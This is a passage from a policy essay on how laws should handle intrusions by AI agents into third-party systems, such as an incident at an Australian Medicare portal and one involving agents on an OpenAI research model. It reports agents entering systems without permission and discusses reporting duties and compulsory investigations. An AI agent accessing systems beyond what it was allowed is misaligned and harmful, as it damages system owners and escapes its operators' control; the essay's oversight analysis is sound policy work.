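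The EU's definition also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that most of the Hugging Face agents ran on, so the definition may not cover the model behind the best-documented intrusion. California's law does not depend on whether a model is released.

None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the system owner. A report to an emergency office in California would not have taken the Medicare portal offline. The laws also cover only a few large developers, not the many organisations that run agents on models they did not train.

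Older rules put the duty to report on the victim. European organisations generally have 72 hours to tell their regulator about a breach of personal data. That deadline and India's six-hour one both start only when the victim becomes aware of the incident. No personal data was involved at the Medicare portal, and officials there advised their minister that the breach had no regulatory implications.

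An audit published before the intrusion found that Services Australia could not compel third parties to share information about breaches involving its credentials, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The audit also found that the agency had made 117 of its 165 reports to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of the breach. A legal deadline therefore does not ensure prompt notice unless somebody enforces it.

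A rule that closed these gaps would apply to anyone who runs an agent, treat entry to a third-party system without permission as reportable whatever the damage, and require notice to the owner as well as to the state. It would have to exclude trivial cases, such as an agent that gets an error message from a mistyped address, or important reports would be hard to find among the rest. Australia's review also asked the government to consider covering near misses and protecting those who report them, and pointed to the country's "limited use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. Such protection is hard to combine with a new criminal offence, because a company that expects prosecution will be less frank. The two can coexist if the law protects only the report, so that prosecutors can still act on evidence of the conduct that they obtain elsewhere.

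### Who should investigate?

The most detailed independent account of an intrusion by agents exists because OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt read transcripts that no outsider had seen. They published findings that embarrassed the company. A government inquiry would probably not have started so soon after the attack.

OpenAI still controlled the terms, and the investigators had only six days and no access to the research model. OpenAI could legally have refused them, and a company with more to hide presumably would. Voluntary investigations will therefore tend to cover the companies that need them least, and investigators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

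Aviation shows how compulsory investigation can work. The US National Transportation Safety Board can take charge of wreckage and recorders and issue subpoenas, while the manufacturer supplies engineers who know the aircraft. The board investigates to find causes, and its conclusions on probable cause are not admissible in damages suits, which makes witnesses less guarded. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major cyber incidents, had no power to compel evidence. It still produced a highly critical report on Microsoft in 2024, with the company's co-operation. The government dismissed its members in January 2025.

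The objections to forcing organisations to hand over transcripts are practical. Transcripts contain customers' data and descriptions of working attacks, so a state that collects them becomes a target for attackers. Few people outside the laboratories can interpret a swarm of agents. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the government's plans by asking where the skilled people would come from.

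Public investigators can also be less open than private ones. The Australian government reviewed the Medicare intrusion itself, and the agencies that conducted the review included Services Australia, whose portal had failed. Ministers published the recommendations but withheld the findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The public has learned more about the Hugging Face attack from investigators OpenAI invited than about the Medicare intrusion from the government's review.

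Compulsory powers are therefore useful mainly for securing what a company could otherwise refuse, such as the preservation of transcripts, access to the model and enough time to investigate. The powers should come with a duty to publish, and the affected owner should not be among the investigators. A full inquiry would be excessive for a small intrusion. In that case, a legal right to the part of the transcript that concerns the owner's system would be enough, so that the owner could compare the operator's account with its own logs.
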